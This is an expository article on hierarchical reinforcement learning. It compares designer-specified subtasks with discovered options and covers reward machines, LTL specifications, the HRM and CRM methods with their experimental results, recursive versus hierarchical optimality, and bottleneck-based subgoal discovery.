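# Specified subtasks and discovered options in hierarchical reinforcement learning

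## Tasks, options and two ways to obtain a subtask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into shorter subtasks. For example, an agent that has learned how to leave a room can then treat "leave the room" as a single move. A designer can specify the subtasks, or the agent can discover them from its own experience. This choice affects both how well the subtasks carry over to new tasks and how closely the agent's behaviour matches what the designer wanted.

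### The decision problem and the option

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives, for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

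G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return, and the same reward on the twentieth step adds about 0.14. An agent that maximizes expected return will therefore prefer short routes even if the designer never mentions speed. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

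A primitive action lasts one time step, such as moving one cell to the left. An option packages a longer course of action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The start set I contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The policy π picks actions while the option runs. The termination function β gives the probability, in each state, that the option ends there. One of their examples is an option for opening a door. The agent may start it wherever there is a door, follows the policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and finishes the option once the door is open. A primitive action can also be treated as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among primitive actions and longer options together.

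A high-level policy chooses which option to run next. Under the usual arrangement, call-and-return, the agent follows the chosen option until the termination function ends it, and only then consults the high-level policy again. The agent's action in a given state therefore depends on which option is running. For example, an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may specify different actions in the same state.

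Learning at the upper level looks much like learning with primitive actions. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, and the option runs for k steps, gathers discounted reward r and ends in state s′. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return it can expect from starting o in s, and moves that estimate part of the way toward

r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′),

where the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. The factor γᵏ accounts for the time the option took. An MDP with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each choice may last a variable number of steps, and the existing convergence results for such processes carry over. Call-and-return does make the agent somewhat rigid, since it has to finish a walk to the door even when something better turns up on the way. Sutton and colleagues showed that it can do better by comparing,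 at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing afresh, and switching when a fresh choice is worth more.

### Four rooms and an office

Two small grid worlds illustrate most of the issues. The four-rooms grid, from the same 1999 paper, has four rooms arranged in a square, with a one-cell doorway between each pair of neighbours. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions, with probability 1/9 each. The only reward is 1, at the goal.

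Sutton and colleagues gave the agent eight options, two per room, each of which walks from anywhere in the room to one of its doorways. The agent then planned by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per pass, so most cells still had a value of zero after two passes. With the doorway options and a goal at a doorway, accurate values reached the whole grid in two passes.

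The doorway options were less useful once the goal moved to the middle of a room. None of them ends there, so planning with those options alone could never completely solve the task. When planning also used the primitive actions, values spread from the goal cell by cell, reached a doorway after two passes, and from then on spread room by room.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an office grid with coffee machines, mail, an office, four marked locations and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The basic task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking a decoration. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and breaking a decoration ends the attempt with no reward.

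This reward does not fit an MDP whose states are just positions on the grid, as a short history in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) shows. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two cells to the office at (4, 4), for a reward of 1. Without the detour, its last move would still have been from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it would have earned nothing. The state therefore has to include some record of the past, in this case just whether the agent has picked up coffee. A reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks the stages of a task and outputs the reward for each one, supplies such a record.

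Researchers still use the office grid as a benchmark, often with harder tasks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) starts with coffee delivery and works up to a patrol of all four marked locations, followed by collecting mail and coffee in either order and going to the office. Another task uses a maze with two coffee machines, a good one worth 1000 and a regular one worth 1.

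### Designer or agent

In the four-rooms experiments, the researchers built the doorway options by hand, including the path each one follows. A designer can instead specify a subtask by stating only what the agent has to achieve, which in this report is usually one step in a formal specification. The agent can then learn how to achieve it. In the office grid, for example, the designer writes "get coffee, then reach the office" and leaves the agent to find the route.

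A discovered option is one whose goal or policy the agent derives from experience, reward or data, without a designer specifying it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines option discovery as constructing the whole set of options, including where each may start, how it behaves and when it ends. The number of possible combinations is enormous, so every practical method assumes something about what a good option looks like. Some methods look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, through which many paths between regions must pass. Option-critic adjusts the options by gradient ascent on the task's reward. Other methods maximize empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence its future state. Discovery still involves design because a person chooses the criterion in each case, but that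 person does not have to know which specific subtasks, such as reaching a doorway, the environment contains.

Authors often use "option", "skill", "subgoal" and "subtask" interchangeably, according to a companion page to *Discovering Temporal Structure*. It helps to reserve "subgoal" for the state or condition that an option is meant to reach. As Luo points out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at McGill University, a subgoal then also determines the termination function, because the option should end when the agent reaches it.

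Researchers hope for much the same benefits whether subtasks are specified or discovered. Klissarov and colleagues organize their survey around exploration, credit assignment, transfer and interpretability, and the four-rooms grid illustrates most of these.

Exploration is the problem of gathering informative experience. An agent that picks primitive actions at random mostly wanders around its starting room, but it crosses the building if it picks doorway options instead. When Sutton and colleagues had agents learn in this grid instead of planning, those with doorway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode.

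Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a delayed reward. An agent that chooses a handful of options has far fewer decisions to consider than one that chooses dozens of single steps. The doorway options also transferred without change when the goal moved from a doorway to the middle of a room, although they were no longer enough on their own.

Hierarchy may make an agent's behaviour easier for people to interpret and correct. An observer can follow a robot's plan to "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" more easily than a stream of joint forces. Klissarov and colleagues note, however, that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour this readable. They also count planning as a benefit that reinforces the others. A model that predicts the outcome of a whole option needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so fewer errors accumulate.

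Restricting an agent to a fixed set of options can rule out the optimal policy, which primitive actions can always express. The survey gives the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a rigid door-opening skill does not include. In the four-rooms learning experiment with the goal in the middle of a room, the agent that had only doorway options did well early but worst in the long run, because it could only run between doorways and sometimes reach the goal by chance. Discovering options can also take more experience and computation than solving the task without any hierarchy, so it makes sense mainly when the agent will reuse them many times. A designer who specifies the subtasks avoids most of that extra work but may specify the wrong ones.

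### Steps that define the task and steps that only help

Who supplied a subtask does not determine its purpose. A subtask is *definitional* if completing it is part of what counts as doing the task, and *instrumental* if it is only a means of doing it. In the office grid, fetching the coffee is definitional, because an agent that arrives at the office without it has not delivered coffee. Passing through a doorway on the way is instrumental. These terms are not established in reinforcement learning, but they are used here because the distinction affects which subtasks ought to transfer and which carry the designer's intent.

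We can tell the two kinds of subtask apart by changing the environment, keeping the task fixed, and checking whether the step is still necessary. Suppose an agent has to deliver coffee to another room. If the wall between the rooms is removed, the agent no longer needs to pass through the doorway, but it still needs to fetch the coffee, because it can't make the delivery without it, however the walls are arranged.

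The answer depends on how one describes the step and which task one holds fixed. If a second machine is installed next to the office, the agent still needs to have coffee but no longer needs to visit the machine by the stairs. If the designer's real aim is to keep someone in the office awake, the coffee is also just a means to an end, and tea might do. So the test sorts steps relative to a stated task, and it cannot show whether the designer stated the right one.

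A step can be unavoidable without being part of the task's definition. In automated planning, *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) calls a fact a landmark if it must be true at some point in every valid plan. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to an office, in a building with one coffee machine and one door into the office. Standing in the doorway and having coffee are both landmarks, but if the office had a second door, the agent could avoid the first doorway and would still need the coffee. One way to discover bottlenecks is to look for states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones, and such a search could well return both the doorway and the coffee machine. Data from a single layout doesn't show which of them a later agent may skip.

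The distinction between definitional and instrumental subtasks does not line up with the distinction between subtasks that designers write and subtasks that agents discover. Designers sometimes write instrumental steps on purpose. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) let a designer give advice in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time. A typical piece of advice is "eventually get to the key, and after that eventually get to the door". A designer could likewise include "go through the door" in a specification as an instrumental step.

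The agent uses such a formula only to decide which unexplored part of the environment to try next. It keeps exploring until nothing reachable is left unknown, so in a deterministic world it eventually finds an optimal policy whatever the advice was. Even an agent advised to walk onto every nail on the map, with a penalty of 10 points per nail, converged on an optimal policy. Good advice made learning much faster. On ten random maps, each a row of four rooms with doors between them, an agent without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to fetch keys and go to doors was not enough, because the agent kept falling into holes. Advice to avoid holes and nails helped more, and combining it with other advice helped most.

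*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) compares using a formula as advice with enforcing it as a strict constraint. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot earns reward for finding trash, which appears more often near people, so the designer supplies the formula "always keep the human visible". A robot that never violated this formula would probably clean badly, since trash could pile up in the other rooms.

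Reward shaping gives the robot extra rewards that steer it toward satisfying the formula. These rewards are designed so that the robot can still recover the best policy for the original reward. In shielding, a filter blocks every action that would violate the formula. Shaping did not outperform shielding when the formulas were accurate. When they were inaccurate, shaping still led to the optimal policy faster than learning without advice, while shielding failed to find it.

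That result supports shaping only because the formulas were instrumental. Suppose the agent were rewarded for any arrival at the office, and "fetch the coffee first" were only advice. The guarantee that the robot can overcome bad advice would then also ensure that the agent eventually learned to skip the coffee. A step that is part of the task's definition therefore has to be in the reward or in a binding constraint.

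Agents can also discover definitional steps. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to learn a reward machine for the office grid without a designer supplying it. In a variant where strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1, the learner recovered both values but made one mistake. In its machine, stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee leads to the stage for carrying weak coffee. This did not affect optimal behaviour in that grid, where the agent should avoid the decorations anyway. But if the route around the decorations were long enough, an agent using this machine would break a decoration for an earlier reward of 1 because discounting would reduce the value of the later reward of 2.

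## How a formal specification is turned into subtasks

The coffee task in the office grid requires an agent to fetch coffee and take it to the office without ever stepping on a decoration. A designer chooses a vocabulary of events, writes this requirement in that vocabulary, and converts it into a reward machine. A learning algorithm can then use the machine's structure to divide the task into subtasks.

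### From a sentence to a reward machine

The requirement is written in terms of propositions rather than coordinates. Propositions are named events that are true or false at each step. For the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues use one proposition for each kind of marked cell: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and the locations A, B, C and D. A labelling function takes one step of experience (a state s, an action a and the next state s′) and returns the set of propositions that are true after that step. It returns {coffee} when the agent steps onto a coffee machine and the empty set when the agent steps onto an unmarked cell.

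LTL combines propositions using the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), together with operators about time. Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, take "next" and "until" as basic and derive the rest. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p is true at some point from now on. "Always p", written □p, means that p is true at every point from now on. The coffee task becomes

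◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration

The first half requires a moment with coffee that the office follows, and the second half rules out decorations throughout.

The next step is to convert the formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads one input at a time and changes state by fixed rules. Programs such as SPOT do this automatically, but the coffee task is small enough to do by hand, by checking after each step which part of the formula remains to be satisfied. In the starting state, u₀, the whole formula remains. Once the agent has coffee, it is in state u₁, where only ◇office ∧ □¬decoration remains. If the agent steps on a decoration, the attempt fails, because nothing the agent does later can make the formula true.

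When the agent reaches the office with coffee, the only remaining requirement is □¬decoration (never break a decoration), and the designer has to decide when the task ends. If the episode continued, the agent might still break a decoration, so the formula could not yet be counted as true. In the office grid, the episode ends on delivery, so the formula can be counted as true at that point. *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that several fragments of LTL, including LTL over finite sequences, can be converted into reward machines that give a reward of 1 on the transition that completes the formula and 0 otherwise.

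Araki and colleagues convert the part of such a formula about what must happen into an automaton, and the part about what must never happen into costs. If those costs are finite, an agent could still step on a decoration when every other route has a higher total cost.

Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state. The function δᵣ assigns a reward function to each machine state. Many tasks need only a *simple* reward machine, where δᵣ returns a number for each transition instead of a function.

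Take again the walk from cell (4, 6) to the coffee machine at (3, 6) and on to the office at (4, 4):

| Step | Move | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) to (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 6) to (4, 6) | none | stays in u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 6) to (4, 5) | none | stays in u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 5) to (4, 4) | office | u₁ to terminal | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

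The discount factor adds a preference for speed that the LTL formula does not contain. The formula is true or false of an episode, however long the episode takes. Suppose the agent can deliver the coffee in 8 steps with a 5% chance of slipping onto a decoration, or in 10 steps with no risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.95 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.45 for the risky route and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the safe one, so the agent will learn to take the risky route. A designer who cares mainly about the probability of satisfying the formula would need a discount factor closer to 1, or a penalty for failure.

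### Pairs of world state and machine state

The machine state records the information about the past that the agent's cell lacks. Cell (4, 5) paired with u₀ is a different state from cell (4, 5) paired with u₁. Moving down to the office always gives a reward of 0 from the first state and 1 from the second.

The pairs also have well-defined transitions. The world moves to s′ with the usual probability p(s′ | s, a), and δᵤ then determines the next machine state. So the pairs form an ordinary MDP, and any algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs will find one for the task. As a baseline, Toro Icarte and colleagues run Q-learning on the pairs, with a separate estimate Q(s, u, a) for each action in each pair. The Q-learning update is the one-step version of the update for options described earlier.

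This works but wastes experience. The baseline keeps separate estimates for when the agent is carrying coffee and when it isn't, so it has to learn to navigate the building twice, even though the walls are in the same place.

### What a finite machine cannot express

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can sort the agent's possible histories into only finitely many classes. This is enough for sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions, but not for unbounded counting. A designer can write a reward machine for "bring three coffees" by giving it a state for each number delivered so far, but "bring as many coffees as there are people in the meeting" needs a new state for every possible attendance.

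Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a stack, a memory that the machine changes by adding or removing an item at the top. In one of their tasks, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes the moves on the way out. An earlier extension by Bester and colleagues adds counters instead. With two or more counters, it can express anything a computer can check, but the number of counter values can make the agent's policy enormous.

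Stacks can cause the same problem, because a policy that depends on the whole stack can grow exponentially in size with the length of the episode. In the maze, however, the top item alone determines which way the agent should go next. Varricchione and colleagues trained an agent that saw only this item, and it learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze.

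Some LTL formulas, such as "visit the charging station infinitely often", cannot be proved true by any finite stretch of behaviour. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines below full LTL in expressive power. A reward machine can run forever and reward every visit, but turning "infinitely often" into rewards without changing which policies are optimal is easy to get wrong. According to *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), Hahn and colleagues found problems with earlier translations and proposed a correct one, and several others followed.

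*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a general translation that preserves optimal policies when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Its reward machines read the full transition, including the world states and the action. An earlier impossibility result still holds for machines that read only the labels.

### One option for each edge

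Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues, derives options directly from a reward machine. It creates one option for each possible move from one machine state to another.

Their example is a task to deliver both coffee and mail to the office. Its reward machine has four non-terminal states: u₀ for having neither item, u₁ for having only coffee, u₂ for having only mail and u₃ for having both. HRM creates nine options. Five of them advance the task:

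- from u₀ to u₁, get coffee before mail;
- from u₀ to u₂, get mail before coffee;
- from u₁ to u₃, get the mail;
- from u₂ to u₃, get the coffee;
- from u₃ to the terminal state, go to the office.

The other four are self-loops, one for staying in each non-terminal state. HRM can drop options known in advance to be useless. In their experiments, the researchers dropped the self-loops and options that led to failure, such as breaking a decoration.

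The option from u to v can start in any world state, provided the reward machine is in u. It ends as soon as the machine state changes or the episode ends. While it runs, the agent learns from a special reward. If r is the ordinary reward for the step, the option receives

- r + r⁺ if the step moves the reward machine from u to v;
- r + r⁻ if the step moves it from u to some other state;
- r if the machine stays in u.

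Here r⁺ is a bonus and r⁻ is a penalty. The gridworld experiments used r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0, so there was no penalty. An agent running the coffee option still has a reason to avoid the mail, because picking it up would end the option without a bonus. Self-loop options receive only r.

The agent trains all the options at once. It can do this because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from steps taken under another. If the agent walks onto the mail cell while looking for coffee, that step also improves the options for fetching mail. Meanwhile, the high-level policy learns from the task's own reward which option to run in each pair of world state and machine state. In u₀, it can learn to fetch whichever item is more convenient from the agent's current position.

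The designer wrote only the reward machine, and the subtasks followed from its edges. Only some edges are definitional subtasks. Having both items on arrival at the office is definitional, since every successful route through the reward machine includes it, but an agent can skip "get coffee before mail" and still do the task by getting the mail first.

Other methods divide a specification slightly differently. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also creates an option for each formula on an edge, but options with the same formula can share a policy. Araki and colleagues train one option per subgoal, regardless of the automaton's structure. For coffee and mail, that gives three options (coffee, mail and the office) instead of five. Options that do not depend on a particular automaton are also easier to reuse in new tasks.

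### Replaying each step for every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method that does not create options. Like the baseline, CRM learns one policy over pairs of world state and machine state, but it learns more from each step.

If the agent walks from (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4) without coffee, the baseline records that the reward machine stayed in u₀ and the reward was 0. But the agent also has the reward machine, so it can work out that the same move in u₁ would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task. CRM adds this second experience to the data, so the agent learns how to finish a delivery before it has ever picked up coffee.

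In general, after a step from s to s′ under action a, CRM generates one experience for every non-terminal machine state u:

⟨s, u, a, δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))⟩

where L is the labelling function. The entries are the world state, the machine state, the action, the reward, the next world state and the next machine state. Q-learning then updates its estimates from all of these experiences, real and hypothetical.

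The hypothetical experiences are accurate because the machine state does not affect how the environment changes. The probability of reaching s′ from s is the same with or without coffee, so each generated experience follows the true probabilities of the MDP of pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues can therefore apply the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. CRM converges to an optimal policy for the whole task if it stores its values in a table and tries every action infinitely often in every pair. The guarantee does not cover CRM with neural networks, or HRM even with a table.

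A reward machine can also supply intermediate rewards. The researchers treat a simple reward machine as a small planning problem, in which the agent can choose any transition, and compute the value v(u) of each machine state. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, this gives 0.9 for u₀, 1 for u₁ and 0 for the terminal states. They add v(u) − γv(u′) to the reward for moving from u to u′, so the agent receives an extra 0.09 for each step it stays in u₀, before it has coffee, and an extra 0.1 for each step it stays in u₁, once it has coffee. This form of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the individual rewards can look odd. For example, breaking a decoration while carrying coffee earns the agent an extra 1, because every terminal state must have the same value.

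### Short-sighted options

HRM can learn a poor policy because each option is trained without regard to what happens after it ends. Suppose a building has two coffee machines. The near one is 2 steps from the start, but it is behind a one-way door, and the office is then 10 steps away. The far one is 4 steps from the start and 3 steps from the office. A delivery takes 12 steps using the near machine and 7 using the far one.

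The coffee option receives a bonus of 1 when the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is worth 0.9 at the start if the agent gets coffee from the near machine on step 2, and about 0.73 if it gets coffee from the far machine on step 4, so the option learns to go to the near machine. But the far machine is better for the whole task, because it leads to a delivery on step 7, worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, while the near machine leads to a delivery on step 12, worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31.

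The high-level policy can't correct the mistake. It may learn that running the coffee option is worth only 0.31, but it has no better option to choose, because both coffee machines make the same proposition true and trigger the same edge, for which HRM has only one option. Keeping the self-loop at u₀ would not help, since its training reward is 0 whichever coffee machine the agent reaches. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same failure in the office grid, where HRM learns to visit the closest coffee machine even though another one allows a shorter delivery.

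One repair is to replace the proposition "coffee" with "near coffee" and "far coffee". HRM identifies each option by the two machine states it connects, so the reward machine also needs two separate states after u₀, one for each source of coffee, each with its own edge to the end of the task. The high-level policy can then compare 0.31 with 0.53 and choose the far coffee machine.

The repair is simpler in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) because the method creates a separate option for each alternative in an edge's formula. A single edge labelled "near coffee or far coffee" would provide both options. Either way, the designer has to know that there are two coffee machines and that the difference matters, which a specification with only the label "coffee" does not require.

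CRM solves the problem without changing the specification. It gives no bonus for reaching u₁, so the agent values coffee only for the delivery that follows. Once the agent has coffee, the value is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the near coffee machine and 0.9² = 0.81 at the far one. Discounting these values over the 2 and 4 steps needed to reach the machines gives 0.31 and 0.53 again, so the agent learns to go to the far machine.

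### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) names these two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest return of all policies that fit the given hierarchy. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. In the building with two coffee machines, the 12-step delivery is recursively optimal because each option completes its subtask as quickly as possible. It is not hierarchically optimal, because "get coffee, then go to the office" also allows the 7-step delivery.

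In MAXQ, the programmer defines a subtask by saying when it ends and may add a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward for ending in a particular state. In Dietterich's example, a robot in a room with two doors tries to reach a goal in the next room and receives a reward of −1 for each move. If the pseudo-reward is 0 for both doors, the robot learns to use the closer door, even from cells where the other door leads to a shorter route overall. Under the best policy, the total reward for the rest of the journey is −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower one. If the programmer uses these numbers as the pseudo-rewards, the robot learns to choose the best door from every cell.

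The same fix works for the coffee task. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the pseudo-rewards would be −10 at the near coffee machine and −3 at the far one, which makes the totals −12 and −7. But the programmer has to know these values in advance, or the agent has to learn them. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them until the policy is hierarchically optimal, but it has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly and is not always faster than solving the problem without the hierarchy.

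Correct pseudo-rewards also make a subtask depend on what comes next. An option that prefers the far coffee machine because the office is nearby is the wrong one for a delivery to a room beside the near machine. Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn each subtask without knowing its context, which makes the subtask easier to share and reuse. Options are therefore short-sighted partly because they are designed to transfer.

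The conflict disappears if a subtask can end in only one state, because then there is no choice of where to end. Araki and colleagues prove that if each subgoal is true in exactly one state, and the rewards ensure that every option reaches its subgoal, then their combination of options earns as much as the best policy without options.

The condition does not hold in two of their experiments, where a simulated robot arm has to reach a sequence of subgoals, each of which is a small sphere instead of a single point. The method that learned from a reward machine without separate subgoal options needed about ten times as many training steps as the method with them, but eventually obtained more reward. The researchers suggest that it could learn to swing the arm through one sphere in a way that helped it reach the next. A designer could not easily remove the options method's disadvantage by listing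 the possible endings, because they vary continuously in position and speed.

A hierarchically optimal policy can still be suboptimal if its hierarchy excludes better policies. For example, a designer who writes "get the coffee, then the mail" rules out the opposite order, which may be faster. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) addresses this problem for reward machines generated by a planner. A reward machine built from a single plan restricts the agent to that plan. One built from all partial-order plans, which fix the order of steps only where it matters, allows policies that are at least as good.

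### The methods in experiments

In the early 2020s, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM, HRM and the baseline in four environments. In the office grid, agents alternated between delivering coffee, delivering mail, patrolling the four marked locations, and delivering both coffee and mail. Over 60 independent trials, the researchers measured average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scored 1. CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally. HRM learned faster at first but then levelled off below the optimum, as expected from the short-sightedness argument. Both did much better than the baseline. Results were similar in another 60 runs on coffee and mail alone, although CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller.

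The crafting world is a grid with raw materials and workshops, where the agent has to make objects. To build a bridge, for example, it has to collect iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The researchers tested ten such tasks on ten random maps, with six trials per map. CRM and HRM again beat the baseline, by a wider margin than before. Rewards are rarer in this world, and ordinary Q-learning made almost no progress.

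HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, shows most clearly when each method works. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6, averaged over 20 runs. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before each turning point. With HRM, the current option rewarded only reaching the point, so the robot arrived at full speed and overran it by a few steps before it could turn.

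The researchers designed the other HalfCheetah task to favour HRM. The robot had to run in one direction past a chain of markers and received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. HRM did best, reaching the last marker in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM replays each step for other machine states, which helps only if one of them would have produced a useful reward, and only the final marker gave one. HRM gave a bonus at every marker, and running toward each marker as fast as possible was close to the best overall policy.

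CRM and HRM need more computation per step than the baseline. With four tasks in the office grid, an average run took 2.9 seconds for the baseline, 32 for CRM and 39 for HRM. In the crafting world with all ten tasks, the times were 1.3, 49 and 62 minutes. The extra time may still be worthwhile, because on the lap task the baseline did no better than acting at random even after 30 million steps, which took over three days. The shaping rewards helped CRM and the baseline in the two grid worlds but hurt HRM there, and they did not help in the continuous environments.

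### Improvements since then

CRM is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only in the limit, and getting there can take a very long time. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* introduces QR-Max, which learns separate, explicit models of how the world state and the reward machine's state change. It estimates where each action leads from each world state once, and uses that estimate for every machine state.

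In a grid with 108 cells, four actions and a reward machine with five states, a method that treats each pair of cell and machine state as an unrelated state has to learn the outcomes of 108 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 combinations. QR-Max has to learn the outcomes of only 108 × 4 = 432 combinations of cell and action, plus at most 108 × 5 = 540 transitions of the reward machine. The experiments used 39 observations of each combination of cell and action, but one observation of each reward machine transition is enough if the machine is deterministic. QR-Max is also guaranteed, with high probability, to follow a policy noticeably worse than optimal for at most a polynomial number of steps.

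The experiments compared QR-Max with QRM, an earlier method that is identical to CRM when both use tables. On a 12 × 9 office map, QRM took about 225,000 steps to match the optimal policy, QR-Max took about 24,000, and a version of QR-Max given the reward machine in advance took about 3,000. The difference was larger in the maze where good coffee gives a reward of 1,000 and regular coffee gives 1. QRM got stuck on the nearer regular coffee and needed 9.9 million steps to reach an optimal policy, while QR-Max needed about 20,000 and the version given the reward machine about 5,600. CRM's objective covers the whole task, but the agent still has to discover that the better coffee exists.

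Furelos-Blanco and colleagues make large specifications easier to manage by letting one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In their crafting world, the reward machine for making a book calls one for paper and one for leather. An equivalent single reward machine can have exponentially more states. Agents learned faster with hand-written hierarchies than with the equivalent single machines. The method still trains each subtask separately, so its policies are at best recursively optimal. For example, an agent could fetch its paper in a way that makes the leather harder to reach.

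All of these methods depend on the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that its labels are always correct, which they acknowledged is unrealistic in many real settings. Recent work such as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* deals with labels that are sometimes wrong.

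## Finding subgoals in the layout of the environment

A reward machine needs a designer to name events such as "coffee" and a labelling function to detect them. An agent can also find subgoals without named events by studying which states lead to which. In a building, it often finds bottleneck states such as doorways.

### From stored moves to an option

The agent explores and stores its transitions. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the states it has visited and whose edges are the moves it has made between them. It scores the nodes and takes the highest-scoring ones as subgoals. Some methods skip the graph and score states directly from the stored paths.

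The agent still has to turn each subgoal into an option. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) describes the procedure most methods followed at the time. The agent sets up a small learning problem with a reward for reaching the subgoal. It then runs its stored transitions through the Q-learning update again, a technique called experience replay, so that value spreads backward from the subgoal. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a cell next to the doorway gets a value of 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, and a cell three steps away 0.81. The option's policy chooses actions that lead to higher values. The termination function ends the option at the subgoal, and the start set usually contains the states the agent visited a few steps before reaching it.

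### Scoring a bottleneck

A small graph is enough to compare the main scores. It has two groups of four cells, joined by a single doorway. Each cell is adjacent only to the doorway and the other three cells in its group.

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, look for what successful paths have in common. They treat each path as a bag of states and use a score called diverse density. The standard formula is

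DD(s) = ∏₊ [1 − ∏ₓ (1 − p(s, x))] × ∏₋ ∏ₓ (1 − p(s, x))

where ∏₊ runs over the successful paths, ∏₋ over the failed paths, and x over the states on each path. The number p(s, x) measures how close x is to s, from 0 for far apart to 1 for identical.

If p is 1 for identical states and 0 for different ones, a state scores 1 when it lies on every successful path and no failed path, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent starts in one group and the goal is in the other. Every successful path includes the doorway, so the doorway scores 1 as long as no failed attempt left the first group. A single attempt that crosses the doorway and then runs out of time reduces its score to 0. A p that can also take values between 0 and 1 makes the score less sensitive to a single failure. The goal also lies on every successful path, so the method has to exclude it and its surroundings.

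Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, search for places where the graph is easy to cut in two. A cut divides the nodes into a set X, which contains a chosen start, and a set Y, which contains a chosen target. Its cost is the total capacity of the edges between them:

c(X, Y) = Σ c(x, y), for x in X and y in Y.

The capacity of the minimum cut equals the maximum flow from the start to the target, and max-flow algorithms find both efficiently. The states at the border of the cut become subgoals.

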